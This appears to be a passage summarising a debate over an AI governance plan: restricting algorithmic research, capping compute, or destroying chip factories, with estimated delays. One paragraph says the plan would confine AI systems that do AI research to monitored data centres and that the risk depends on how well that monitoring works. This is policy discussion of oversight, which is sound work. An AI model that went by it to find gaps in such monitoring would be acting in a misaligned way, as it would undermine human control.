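Some critics fear that a small group could find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then be of little use, and compulsory publication could spread the discovery around the world. One critic wants to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearance and make sharing results a crime, as governments have done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

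A defender of the plan replied that sudden breakthroughs far below frontier scale have been rare. People have had a long time to think about brain-like designs and have not succeeded, which suggests that such designs are hard to find. He would worry more if Plan A greatly increased effort on that kind of research.

Under this plan, someone might still find an algorithm that improves AI without much compute. Anyone could study the leading companies' methods and buy compute to test their own ideas. By the mid-2030s, there would also be millions of AI systems about as able as the best human experts. The plan would keep AI systems that do AI research in the monitored data centres and check how people used the others, so the risk would depend heavily on how well the monitoring worked. Most past gains appear to have depended on scale, which makes such an algorithm less likely, but that evidence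 covers only the methods people have already found.

Secrecy would not remove the danger either. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and each could use it without telling the other. Another critic points out that new techniques might also increase the danger from models that anyone can already download, perhaps greatly, and nobody could recall them.

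### Restricting chips instead

Other critics would keep the agreement but restrict compute and let algorithms improve. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another doubts that officials could control research at all. He imagines an Indian company that leaves important details out of a published paper while an American regulator with 200 staff is busy with other complaints. By the time anyone investigates, several other companies have copied the technique. He expects such regulation to slow progress by a factor of two at most, and is much more confident that governments can control chips and the machines that make them.

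If he is right, restricting compute would delay AI for much longer. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year and training compute would grow 4.6-fold, halving algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would leave overall progress at 79 per cent of its former speed. Stopping compute growth would leave it at about 21 per cent, assuming that algorithmic progress would also halve, as guessed earlier. Plan A could still delay AI for longer than the 79 per cent figure suggests, because it caps capabilities, but governments would have to keep companies below a cap that their computers could easily exceed.

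The same critic suggests destroying many existing chips and the factories and equipment that make them. He estimates that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not immediately restart the race. A supporter of Plan A answered that hidden chips would then be much more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 of them would matter little beside Plan A's enormous data centres, but could dominate a world that had given up advanced computing. In ten years, the project might also make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. The critic replied that most chips wear out after about five years of use, and that spies would probably discover the project.

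The forecasters say this alternative is plausibly as good as their own plan. One of their objections is that governments would gain less from the extra time without advanced AI systems to help with safety research. How much that matters depends on how long the agreement lasts. The critic thinks a world that had dismantled its chip industry could go a very long time without restarting the race, and might become more peaceful and democratic in the meantime. The forecasters expect agreements to break down much sooner, and want to have made progress on safety by then.
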